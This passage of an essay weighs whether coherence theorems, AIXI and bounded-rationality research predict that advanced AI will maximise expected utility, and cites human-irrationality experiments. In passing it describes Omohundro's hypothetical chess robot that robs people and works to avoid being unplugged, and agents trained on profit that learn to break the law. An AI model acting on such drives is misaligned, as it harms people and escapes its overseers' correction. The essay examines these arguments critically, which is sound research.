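In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Bales, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, is less persuaded by Thornley. He wants a model that predicts what a machine would do, whereas he takes Thornley to be asking whether a machine would really decide by maximising expected utility. In a footnote, he says he suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds for his purpose, but he doesn't argue for it. The agent with the egg may indeed lose a penny, but to predict that advanced machines will have complete preferences, we would need a reason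 to think that they won't adopt a rule as simple as Thornley's.

### Sticking to a plan, and paying to avoid tiny risks

The woman with the switch can also avoid paying a second penny by remembering and following the plan she made before the toss, which was to set the switch to B and leave it there. She then pays only one penny and gets the 45% chance of \$5 million that she preferred at the outset. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this kind of *resolute choice* in a 1990 book.

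She gives up more by sticking to her plan than the owner of the egg does by following Thornley's rule. When the coin lands tails, she could have a million dollars for another penny, and she has to refuse even though she would then prefer to take it. If she foresees that she will give in, she might instead decline to pay the first penny. That saves her money but leaves her with a 50% chance of \$1 million. She wanted the 45% chance of \$5 million, so she would gladly pay someone to lock the switch at B.

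In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and its choice at each point depends only on what can still happen. A resolute chooser can break independence safely by letting her choice depend on possibilities that are now closed, such as the coin landing heads. Some people regard this as irrational, and others call it keeping one's word. The theorem doesn't settle who is right or which kind of agent a machine would be.

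According to Bales, there is no money-pump argument for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but won't give up B for a gamble between A and C, however slight the risk of C. Let A-minus be A less a penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A-minus to B. Then it also prefers A-minus to any such gamble, so it will pay a penny to remove the risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or one in a billion.

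The agent isn't certain to lose anything by bargaining this way, although it looks unwise, because each payment really does reduce its risk. Bales imagines a machine that counts the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad and would therefore pay something to avoid any chance of it. A swindler might promise this machine an infinite benefit for £100. But the machine would have to compare the offer with other ways of pursuing infinite benefits, and giving £100 to a probable liar presumably wouldn't be the best one.

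He suggests that we could drop continuity and use a more general mathematical model, or keep it as a simplifying assumption. Either option would be sensible, but under both, the forecast no longer depends on the threat of exploitation alone.

### Every behaviour maximises something

The woman with the switch could be defended in another way. Winning nothing may be more painful after turning down a certain million than in a lottery she was likely to lose anyway. If these are different outcomes, she can give them different utilities, and her original choices don't break independence. We could test this defence by having the prize go to a charity and never telling her the result. But if we let her describe outcomes as finely as she likes, it is hard to find any behaviour that breaks the axioms.

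The same excuse is available to an agent Bales describes, which starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent might have wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. If so, it got what it wanted each time, and three cents may have been a fair price.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, takes this to its limit. For any agent whatever, let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ an action it might take next, and define

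$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent would in fact do } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A utility function can assign 1 to whatever an agent does at each step and a lower score to anything else it could have done. The agent then maximises that function. Such a function can be constructed for a robot that only twitches, and for an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A.

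Nobody can exploit the twitching robot, because it has no preferences to exploit. It also isn't dangerous to anyone out of its reach. Yet it counts as an expected utility maximiser. So even if we can represent a machine as maximising expected utility, it may not pursue any goals.

The robot need not be stupid. Shah points out that it could contain an excellent model of the world, able to predict what each possible action would bring about, and still twitch because the model has no influence on the robot's actions. Nobody would want to build such a robot, but that is a fact about what people want from machines, which no theorem about preferences implies.

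The construction also weakens a familiar warning, that a powerful machine with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some complete histories of the world and 0 to others, and by mistake gives 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe. This function is slightly wrong, but the error leads to nothing worse than a sore toe. The warning is persuasive when the error concerns something the machine pursues across many situations, such as what makes people's lives go well. Shah therefore thinks we should state the warning as one about wrong goals.

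### Agents that care about outcomes

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he never meant the argument to apply to a twitching robot. In each of his examples, we know beforehand what the agent wants. Robert wants to save lives, and Alice wants more fruit. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* says explicitly that pure logic doesn't give Robert the aim of saving lives. But once we know he has that aim, if his money could have saved another child, his budget fails by his own standard, and he can't excuse it by claiming that he wanted that exact sequence of payments.

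On this reading, we first find out roughly what a machine is trying to achieve, then use the theorems to reason about how it will pursue that. A machine that is useful for many tasks and can get past many kinds of obstacle must be doing more than twitching, so we already know something about its aims. I mostly accept this as a reading of Yudkowsky, but it means the theorems no longer give us a reason to think that the machine has goals, which are the source of most of the danger.

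Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks Shah's objection proves less than it seems to. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it could still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others, which is what matters for forecasting. She also points out that whether a creature is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can make sense of its behaviour.

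Grace calls the twitching creature Alex. Suppose Alex has real preferences that don't include making exactly those twitches. If Alex can notice the conflict and change itself, it will do so and stop twitching. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a rest, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we would expect the quarrelling couple to eventually agree and drive off.

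Her more realistic case is a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership. It agrees to pay \$5 a week, then upgrades to \$7 a week for a membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays \$6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. Shah's construction would supply a utility function that favours this exact series of purchases. But if the assistant actually prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change.

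Grace expects a creature that becomes more coherent to want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. For example, if it sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes refuses, she expects it to settle on a steady rate, such as twelve blue balls for a red one, rather than develop an unrelated desire. She concludes that pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards pursuing goals more effectively, and so at least weakly towards danger.

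It is unclear how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts lists four conditions that must hold before the risk of loss will change an entity from within. The entity must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, have the power to alter its own preferences, and respond to the loss by becoming coherent. It might instead conclude that, since each swap was good, losing the money must have been good too. Grace notes that humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make Allais's choices. The argument also may not apply to a system that has only habits and no preferences.

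### Outcomes or actions

Discussion in 2025 and 2026 has focused on what a machine's utility function would range over. The utility function of Omohundro's chess robot counts only games won, so the robot robs people whenever that helps it win. But the theorems also allow utility functions over whole histories, including the agent's own actions.

A trading program might be built to maximise only profit, even by breaking the law. We can define a second program that gets a utility of 1 for copying the first program's trade when that trade is legal, 1 for making no trade when it is illegal, and 0 for anything else. The second program maximises its utility as faithfully as the first does, and it never makes an illegal trade. Real chess programs play far better than any human and are safe for a simpler reason. They choose only among legal moves, so breaking into another computer is never one of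 their options.

Those who expect more dangerous machines accept that such utility functions are possible, but reply that someone still has to write down one with the desired properties, or at least show that training would produce one. They add that such a function may be too complicated for any training process to find. They also warn against vague combinations of motives. If a machine follows one utility function in some situations and another elsewhere, then while following the first it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it always does.

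Reinforcement learning might seem to supply the missing premise, since developers reward agents for results. Results are often much easier to score than conduct. A trading firm knows its profit every evening, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. An agent trained on profit alone has many chances to learn to pursue profit but few to learn respect for the law. As developers train agents by results on longer tasks, it becomes more plausible that those agents will care about outcomes.

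But developers can reward actions as well. A training method called MONA rewards an agent for its immediate results and for an overseer's approval of its action, but not for what happens later. Developers could also train a ruthless agent first and then train a second to imitate it except where it breaks the rules, which would take roughly two training runs instead of one. These methods would help little if the first agent could do harm before anyone copied it, or if the overseer couldn't tell an honest action from a deceptive one. These are questions about how much training the methods require and how reliably they work, and as Levine warned, an agent may not adopt the reward as its goal anyway. So reinforcement learning gives the premise some support, but because of how developers train machines, not because of the theorems.

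How far a goal extends matters too. Bales gives the example of a utility function that adds 1 for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. Such a function could give a machine a reason to survive and gather resources indefinitely. A machine whose goal was to win this afternoon's game, using only the board, would have much less reason to do so and could be just as coherent.

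### Whether it pays to be unexploitable

Even if a machine has goals and its inconsistencies leave it open to exploitation, removing the inconsistencies might not be worth anyone's effort. Bales considers pressures from human engineers, from competition between systems, and from the use of AI to improve AI. He thinks these will make machines less exploitable than they would otherwise have been, but probably not completely unexploitable.

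A money pump does no harm if nobody operates it. To exploit a machine's circular preferences about some rare mineral, a trader would have to know about them, want to take advantage of them, and have some of the mineral to trade. Ordinary events could also lead a machine to choose in circles without any trader, but only if its inconsistent preferences were about choices it happened to face.

Perfect consistency would also be poor protection against a determined opponent. Most people who lose money to others don't lose it through circular preferences. Fraudsters lie to them, employers use their economic power, and better-informed investors take the other side of their trades. A perfect expected utility maximiser could lose money in all these ways. An engineer with limited time might protect a machine better by teaching it about the stock market than by making its preferences more consistent.

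Another drawback of consistency is the computing it requires. Bales adds a less obvious one, which arises when a machine designs its own successor. Suppose the machine prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and gives its successor the same preferences except that the successor prefers A to C. The successor is consistent, but it will pay to exchange C for A, which makes things worse by the original machine's preferences. Omohundro expected machines both to repair their inconsistencies and to protect what they value, but a machine with circular preferences can't repair them without giving up at least one of them.

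Bales also looks at institutions that have survived strong competition. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board has circular preferences even though each director's preferences are consistent. Competition hasn't driven companies to abandon majority voting, presumably because money pumps rarely arise in practice or because the benefits of voting outweigh the losses.

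He admits that the comparison with boards is only suggestive, and he leaves open whether machines would exploit one another in ways that humans don't. An opponent that obtained a machine's source code could search it for inconsistencies at leisure, and a program like the salesman in the earlier example could look for them on a scale that no human trader could match. If so, machines would benefit more from being consistent, but they would still have most reason to be consistent in situations they often meet, or where an opponent could do serious damage. Bales thinks we can defend the forecast that machines under pressure to perform well will move closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in those situations, but may never fully reach it.

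### What the proofs support in each use

We can test expected utility theory as a description of existing minds only if we decide what counts as an outcome before we watch someone choose. The theorems leave that decision to us. If we can redescribe the outcomes afterwards, no choice can refute the theory, and it fits a chief executive and a twitching robot equally well. The theorems give psychologists something to test, but only experiments can show how people or machines choose.

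The proofs are more useful as advice. Someone who finds that her preferences are circular has good reason to reconsider them, and so does a hospital administrator who could save more lives with the same money. The advice is weaker for a person who can't rank an egg against an album, since she can avoid loss by remembering what she has turned down. A person who makes Allais's choices can also avoid the double payment if she sticks to a plan she no longer likes. An engineer can likewise leave some of a machine's preferences incomplete, and the machine need not waste money as a result.

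The theorems support only a conditional prediction. If a machine chooses based on outcomes, can rank all of them, ignores options that are no longer available, and loses enough by being inconsistent to make fixing the inconsistency worthwhile, we should expect it to behave more like an expected utility maximiser. Whether advanced machines will meet these conditions depends on how developers train them, what computing costs, and what the machines have to compete against.

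## The computing cost of ideal rationality

An agent has to find the best action before taking it, and the theorems leave out the time and memory this search uses. Critics of the forecast about machines therefore object that no physical mind, human or artificial, matches the ideal agent, because none could do the calculation.

### Forty times the work for one more move

Omohundro's 2012 chapter gives a formula for the rational action. At each time from 1 to $N$, a system receives a sensation $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. Its utility function $U$ scores whole sequences of sensations, and $P$ gives the probability of each sequence if the system acts in a certain way. The rational action at time $t$ is

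$$A_t^R=\arg\max_{A_t}\sum_{S_{t+1},\dots,S_N}U(S_1,\dots,S_N)\,P(S_1,\dots,S_N\mid A_1,\dots,A_t,A_{t+1}^R,\dots,A_N^R)$$

where "arg max" means the action that makes the sum largest. This is the umbrella calculation extended over time. The system considers every way its future could go, assumes that it will also choose rationally later on, and picks the action with the best average. Learning needs no separate rule, because each new sensation changes which futures are probable.

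According to Omohundro, the straightforward calculation takes on the order of $N \times S^N \times A^N$ steps, where $S$ is the number of possible sensations and $A$ is the number of possible actions. For a robot in a maze that has ten possible sensor readings and can move in four directions, that is on the order of $N \times 40^N$ steps.

- Planning 10 moves: 10 × 10¹⁰ × 4¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷ steps
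- Planning 20 moves: 20 × 10²⁰ × 4²⁰, or about 2 × 10³³ steps

A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would finish the first calculation in a tenth of a second but would need about 70 million years for the other.

Faster computers add few moves to the robot's planning, because each extra move multiplies the work by slightly more than forty. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year, counting better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms together. Ten years of such growth would let the robot plan about six moves further ahead. For a robot with a camera, each extra move would multiply the work by far more, because it has vastly more than ten possible sensations.

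Some problems, though, have shortcuts that take far less computation than brute force. Suppose the maze has ten squares, the robot always knows which one it is in, only its present square affects what happens next, and its score is a sum over moves. It can then work backwards from the last move. For each move, square and direction, it averages over the ten squares where it might land. That takes 10 × 10 × 4 × 10 = 4,000 steps for ten moves and 8,000 for twenty, so a cheap computer could be perfectly rational in this maze.

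The shortcut fails when the robot can't see everything that matters. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite a proof that deciding whether any plan reaches a given expected score is PSPACE-complete when part of the world is hidden, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Keeping exact beliefs about the hidden part also takes a lot of computation because, as Levine points out, it requires a sum over every state the world might be in. Thirty unknown yes-or-no facts give more than a billion states. One alternative he describes is to restrict the agent's beliefs to some simple family and use the member closest to the exact answer.

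So the objection holds for the literal ideal, except in small or orderly worlds. It is weaker against Omohundro's claim, which was only that machines would come closer to the ideal than humans do. Genewein and colleagues also caution that such limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation.

### AIXI, the limiting case

Omohundro's formula takes the probabilities as given. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter supplied a general way to assign them and called the resulting agent AIXI. As Hutter explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), AIXI combines decision theory with a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s.

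Solomonoff's method treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data. A program $p$ that is $|p|$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-|p|}$, so a ten-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit program about one in a million. The probability of seeing data $x$ comes from adding up the weights of all programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\ \text{prints}\ x\ldots}2^{-|p|}$$

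Given the digits 0101010101, the short program that repeats 01 forever outweighs longer programs that print the same ten digits and then continue differently. AIXI extends this method to worlds that respond to actions. It discards the programs that conflict with its experience, averages over the rest, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

No agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI across all computable worlds, weighted in this way, but other agents can do better in particular worlds. For example, in a building where the prize is always behind the left door, a machine that can only turn left will beat AIXI at first.

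No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to determine whether a program that is running without printing anything will ever print output that matches AIXI's observations. In general, the only way to find out what a program prints is to run it, and some programs run forever without printing anything more. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can identify all the programs that never finish.

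Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's choices are harder to compute than some other uncomputable quantities. For those quantities, a computer can keep revising an estimate that eventually comes as close as you like to the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has. This isn't possible for AIXI's choices, for two reasons. Two actions may be exactly equally good, and although either would then do, the agent can't establish that they are tied. Also, when the future has no end, the usual definition of value assumes that the agent survives for ever. The agent can avoid both difficulties by accepting any action within a small margin of the best and using a different definition of value. This matters to Leike and Hutter because they think an ideal that no computer could even approach would be useless for guiding practical research.

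Hutter's remedy, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs up to *l* bits long that run for at most *t* steps per turn. He shows that it does better, in a sense he defines, than any other agent within those limits. AIXI*tl* itself takes about $t \times 2^l$ steps per turn. If *l* is 100 bits, roughly a dozen typed characters, $2^l$ is about 10³⁰.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, avoids the difficulties of infinite sets by defining AI over finite ones, which he considers adequate for a finite universe. This makes the problem computable, but the computation can still take too long to be practical. Planning twenty moves by brute force in the maze, which is also finite, would take 70 million years.

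### What an unreachable limit is good for

Hutter offers AIXI as a definition that states precisely what problem an agent has to solve in tasks such as driving a car. Unlimited computing power would make chess trivial, because a program could search every possible game, but it would not make driving trivial, because nobody had stated exactly what problem a driver has to solve.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, treat AIXI as an upper bound. Forecasters can extrapolate from today's systems, or start from the most that any system could achieve and work down. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't a direct guide to building a modern engine. The comparison is fair, but it also shows why AIXI is a poor basis for prediction. Someone who knows the maximum efficiency of an engine can reject any claim that exceeds it, but still can't tell how close next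 year's model will come.

On the practical side, they argue that prediction could in principle do most of what AIXI does, so training a large model to predict text and then adding planning looks like a rough approximation of AIXI with limited computing power. They say that such arguments are neither complete nor conclusive, and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Direct attempts to approximate AIXI have been modest. According to Hutter's review *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), brute force was feasible for repeated two-player games with two moves each, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

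The limit also depends on the choice of starting weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes results showing that a bad choice can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. Suppose the weights strongly favour worlds in which any departure from a certain routine ends all future reward. If the routine yields tolerable rewards, AIXI will follow it forever and never discover that it could have departed without losing all future reward, even though its beliefs obey the laws of probability throughout.

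AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable worlds and is itself uncomputable. This defect matters more for Omohundro's argument, since his chess robot protects its hardware and rewrites its code, and it can reason about doing so only if it has some model of itself as a machine. Genewein and colleagues point to recent work that extends the theory to agents with such a model.

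### Standards a physical machine can meet

The economist Herbert Simon started from the fact that real decision makers have limited time and limited ability to deliberate. He said that an agent *satisfices* when it sets a standard in advance and stops searching once it finds an option that meets it. For example, someone looking for a flat might decide to take the first one that rents for under £1,200 a month and is within half an hour of work. If one flat in ten qualifies, she will view ten on average, even if thousands are on the market. She may miss a better one, but she doesn't have to rank them all.

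Simon called the general subject *bounded rationality* and was reluctant to define it. *Humans* (Griffiths, 2019) mentions a letter in which he made clear that the vagueness was deliberate. Satisficing describes many people and organisations well, but as advice it doesn't specify how high the flat-hunter should set her standard, or whether she should search in some other way.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian tried to supply a general standard. They point out that a chess program that searches to the end of every game would choose the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and so lose the game. It could first calculate how long to think about each move, but that calculation also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

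Their solution was to compare whole programs instead of actions. Let $M$ be a particular machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $E$ the situations it will face. The *bounded-optimal* program is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,E)$$

where $V$ is the expected utility of what happens when that machine runs program $l$, including any harm done by slowness. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number about 20 million digits long. At least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess. The standard is therefore achievable by definition, though nobody knows which program achieves it, and the designer now has the problem of searching for it.

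For simpler machines, Russell and Subramanian could construct a program and prove that it was the best. They consider an automatic mail sorter, which must choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. In a numerical example of this kind of problem, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine has three rules. The rules take two, five and seven seconds and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish in time. The slowest rule does so only 30% of the time, so on its own it averages 0.21. The middle rule finishes in time half the time and averages 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. On a machine twice as fast, the middle rule would average 0.375 and the slowest 0.455, so the most accurate rule would become the better choice.

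The designer still judges the program by expected utility, but the program needn't calculate it or contain a utility function. Its choices needn't always be coherent either. If removing an inconsistency would use time or memory that does more good elsewhere, the best program for that machine will keep the inconsistency.

*Resource-rational analysis* applies a similar standard to people. Griffiths, a psychologist at Princeton, asks which of the methods available to a mind strikes the best balance between expected utility and the cost of computing. His example is Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Suppose someone judges the game by imagining a few outcomes and averaging how good they are. If she imagines them at their true odds, she needs 38 to be 99.9% sure that the bullet turns up at least once. (Griffiths says about 51, which is the figure for 99.99%.)

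She would do better to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how much they matter. If death counts as −1,000 and survival as +1, more than 99% of her imagined outcomes will involve the bullet, and she can refuse at once. A mind that works this way will overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Griffiths suggests this is why snorkellers think too much about sharks. The habit may still be sensible for a mind that can imagine only a few outcomes.

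He doesn't defend every mistake like this. When someone asked about people who eat too much sugar and fat, he replied that he wasn't claiming to explain all such behaviour. The method also has a weakness. If a theorist can choose how many resources a computation uses after seeing what somebody does, almost any behaviour will come out as resource-rational, much as a utility function can be found for Shah's twitching robot. The analysis is informative only when there is independent evidence of the resources the computations use.

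### Omohundro's ladder

Omohundro similarly imagined a fully rational designer choosing the best system that could run on a given amount of computing power, and described how that system would change as the amount grew.

| System | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Constant action | It always does the same thing, such as moving left in a world where the reward is at the left end |
| Stimulus-response | It looks up an action for its present sensation |
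| Simple learning | It estimates a few unknown quantities, such as the payouts of two levers |
| Deliberative | It builds a model of its surroundings and plans with it |
| Meta-reasoning | It also models parts of its own reasoning and improves them |
| Self-improving | It models all its own behaviour and can redesign itself completely |
| Fully rational | It carries out the formula |

In a simple enough world, the least rational system does as well as the most rational one. In harder worlds more computing helps, but usually by less and less, because the first improvements capture the broad structure of the environment and later ones add finer detail. A designer should stop adding computing when another unit costs more than it brings in. Omohundro used this tradeoff to explain why insects with tiny brains persist alongside mammals. It is also a reason to expect designers to leave many machines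 well short of full rationality, although the stopping point will rise as computing gets cheaper.

Omohundro's insects dodge predators because evolution favoured ancestors that fled, so they do not show, as he intended, that the drives survive such limits. The system that always moves left has no tendency to protect itself, and would acquire one only if its designer had a use for it. The chess robot, by contrast, worked out from its goal that it should avoid being unplugged. That takes a model of the world and some planning, so the robot must be at least on the deliberative rung. Limited computing would therefore stop only quite simple machines from acquiring the drives this way.

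### What "closer to the ideal" means

Omohundro's comparison of machines and humans assumes that their distance from ideal rationality can be measured. Stuart Armstrong, who had helped to analyse Omohundro's 2008 paper, argued in a later essay that humans' distance from the ideal depends enormously on the measure used.

A single score could combine everything a person cares about, such as health, friends and security. Someone acting at random would score 0, and an agent with the same aims and unlimited computing power would score 1. That agent could cure diseases after reading a few research articles, or write a superintelligent program to do everything else. Armstrong guessed that a human would score 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, which is almost the same as acting at random.

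A person who takes twenty steps to reach a door could go wrong at each one. Even with only two options per step, random movement would follow the same path about once in a million attempts. Over a day of walking, eating and talking, people steer events into a tiny fraction of the outcomes that random movement could have produced, so by this measure they look very rational.

On Armstrong's first scale, a machine a billion times better than a human might score 10⁻⁹¹. The machine would be closer to the ideal than the human, as Omohundro predicted, but both would still score practically zero. We can learn little from this comparison about whether the ideal is a good guide to the machine's behaviour.

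Counting inconsistencies gives another answer. A chess program that looks one move ahead and only counts pieces may never contradict itself. A grandmaster may have circular preferences among three openings and still beat the program every time. The program is closer to the ideal in consistency, even though the grandmaster gets better results. Anyone who forecasts that machines will be "more rational than humans" therefore needs to specify whether they mean more consistent or more successful, because evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

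Repairing flaws one at a time can even make decisions worse. Griffiths mentions that optimism helps a planner who can't see far enough ahead. For example, a woman with twenty years left in her career is considering a course that costs 3 units in the first year. It has a 50% chance of bringing her 1 unit in each of the other nineteen years, so its true expected value is −3 + 0.5 × 19 = 6.5, and she should take it. But she looks only five years ahead and is too optimistic, putting the chance of success at 90%. (The numbers are illustrative.)

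| | Looks five years ahead | Looks twenty years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Believes 90% | −3 + 0.9 × 4 = 0.6, accepts | −3 + 0.9 × 19 = 14.1, accepts |
| Believes 50% | −3 + 0.5 × 4 = −1, refuses | −3 + 0.5 × 19 = 6.5, accepts |

She accepts the course with both flaws, and would also accept it with neither. If somebody corrects only her optimism, she refuses it and gives up an expected 6.5 units. But if the benefits of the course stopped after five years, its true value would be −1, and her optimism would lead her to accept it mistakenly. Whether a flaw does harm depends on her other flaws and on the choices she faces.

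A self-improving machine could avoid this trap by testing repairs in combination and keeping whichever set worked best. But forty suspected flaws allow about a trillion combinations of repairs, so the machine would have to test only some of them, and it might settle on a design that no single repair can improve.

### Goals that nobody can rank

The essay *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* argues that very capable machines will have incoherent preferences because of what makes them capable. A superintelligence should be able to make new discoveries, so it has to pursue searches whose results it can't foresee. A scientist who looks for alien life might bring about an invasion, a peaceful meeting, or just a Nobel prize. Depending on the result, the search could belong near the top or the bottom of her preferences. The essay assumes that she has no reason to think one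 result likelier than another, and treats averaging them as arbitrary, so she can't rank the search coherently. Yet her strategy isn't dominated, because she values the search itself and being first to know something helps protect her from exploitation.

The best reply came from a commenter who expected preferences to rank states of the world rather than the data an agent uses to estimate them. The scientist can consistently prefer a peaceful meeting to a quiet Nobel prize, and a quiet Nobel prize to an invasion, without knowing which the telescope will lead to. The woman with the umbrella doesn't know whether it will rain either. If the scientist also values searching for its own sake, a utility function can include that.

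The author answered that nobody can rank states of the world directly. People rank representations built from data, and the link between a representation and the world is never certain. This makes it plausible that the scientist has no preference between some options, because she can't yet describe the outcomes well enough to compare them, but it doesn't show that her preferences contradict one another. Gaps in her preferences would violate completeness, but an agent with such gaps can still avoid dominated strategies by following Thornley's rule about options already turned down.

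Another commenter asked whether undecidability, a limit discovered by Turing and Kurt Gödel, might prevent a superintelligence from fully ranking its options. The author thought this was a related but separate problem. It is closer to the question of how much computation ideal rationality requires. A machine could have a complete ranking of outcomes and all the relevant facts and still be unable to work out which of two plans leads to the better outcome.

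Levine describes *logical induction*, a method for reasoners in this position. It gives unproved statements prices, like shares, and revises them as proofs come in. Its defining guarantee is that no trader with limited computing power and a limit on the amount at risk can make unlimited profits from those prices. A reasoner could therefore have some protection from exploitation without knowing everything that follows from its beliefs. But the guarantee still allows finite losses, and the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

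## How far evolution left humans and animals irrational

Omohundro's comparison of machines with humans rests partly on the claim that evolution removes a flaw only when it harms animals in situations they actually encounter. He used this claim to explain why the bird in his example could keep attacking a car bumper. If he is right, people should choose well in situations like those their ancestors often faced, and badly in unfamiliar ones. Experiments support some of this, but they also show people making choices that violate the axioms for other reasons.

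### Gambles, wheels and Linda

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 72 people the four Allais gambles, with imaginary prizes in Israeli pounds. When one option was a certain 2,400, 82% took it. When neither option was certain, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. About 61% made both choices, which together violate Independence.

The result is less robust than its fame suggests. Pavlo Blavatskyy and two colleagues reviewed 81 such experiments in 2022 and found that the pattern appears mostly when the prizes are large and hypothetical. In some designs people show the opposite pattern, which also violates Independence. This looks like the kind of flaw Omohundro had in mind, since our ancestors never had to choose between printed odds of 33% and 34%. But the preference for certainty is probably older than printed odds. Pothos and Pleskac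 (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, cite experiments in which animals also favour the safer of two options when it guarantees a good outcome.

Tversky had looked for circular preferences ten years earlier. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of \$5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of \$4.00. Each step added one twenty-fourth to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. He showed the chances only as shaded slices of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. After a first session with 18 Harvard students, he kept the eight who seemed most likely to have circular preferences and showed them every pair twenty times. Most of them tended to choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles, but the better chance between the first and last.

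That preference is circular, but circular preferences are hard to tell from wavering ones. Someone who likes the first gamble best on Monday and the last one best on Tuesday will make some circular choices by accident. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's figures in 1985 with a stricter test and found that only one of the eight students departed significantly from transitivity. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, note that several experiments with money lotteries had found substantial violations. They asked people to compare states of health instead, allowed for mistakes, and found no substantial or systematic violations.

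There is rather little evidence that people have the flaw that the simplest money pump exploits. This fits Omohundro's premise, since people have always had to make repeated trade-offs and may have become fairly good at them. It also leaves machines less room to do better than people in this respect.

The conjunction problem concerns beliefs. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and was very concerned about discrimination as a student. They gave 142 students just two options and asked which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students picked it.

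When Klaus Fiedler asked in 1988 how many out of 100 women like Linda would fit each description, the share of people making the error fell from 91% to 22%. In 2001, Kahneman and a critic, Ralph Hertwig, published joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The error persisted in some versions of the frequency question and disappeared in others. Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated that work in 2021 and also found that asking for a number of people does not reliably eliminate the error.

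### Problems in a familiar form

Fiedler's result is typical of a larger body of work by Gerd Gigerenzer and by the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. They argue that psychologists had been testing people with problems in a form that no human met until recently. Our ancestors noticed how many of the animals they saw were lame, but they never came across a "5% false positive rate".

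People solve some probability problems more often when the problems are stated as numbers of people. In 1978, researchers asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. They asked how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease. Only 18% gave the right answer, about 2%, and the most common answer was 95%. Counting people makes the right answer easier to see. Out of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so about one in 51 people who test positive has the disease. Cosmides and Tooby later found that 12% of Stanford students solved the original version and 76% solved one that used numbers of people.

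Later averages are much lower. In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined results from 35 articles on such problems and found that stating the problems as counts raised the success rate from about 4% to about 24%. That is a large improvement, but about three quarters of people still got the problem wrong in the form said to suit them.

Cosmides found a similar effect in logic. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To find out whether the rule is true, you must turn over E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break it. Usually about one person in ten gets this right. But if the cards stand for drinkers, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age, about three quarters correctly choose the cards for the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old.

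Familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Cosmides invented a tribe in which a man must have a tattoo before he may eat cassava root, and about three quarters of her subjects solved that version too. When she presented an equally strange rule as a plain fact about the tribe, only about a fifth did. She concluded that people have an evolved ability to spot cheats. Critics reply that looking for people who break a rule is a different task from finding out whether a general statement is true, and may be easier.

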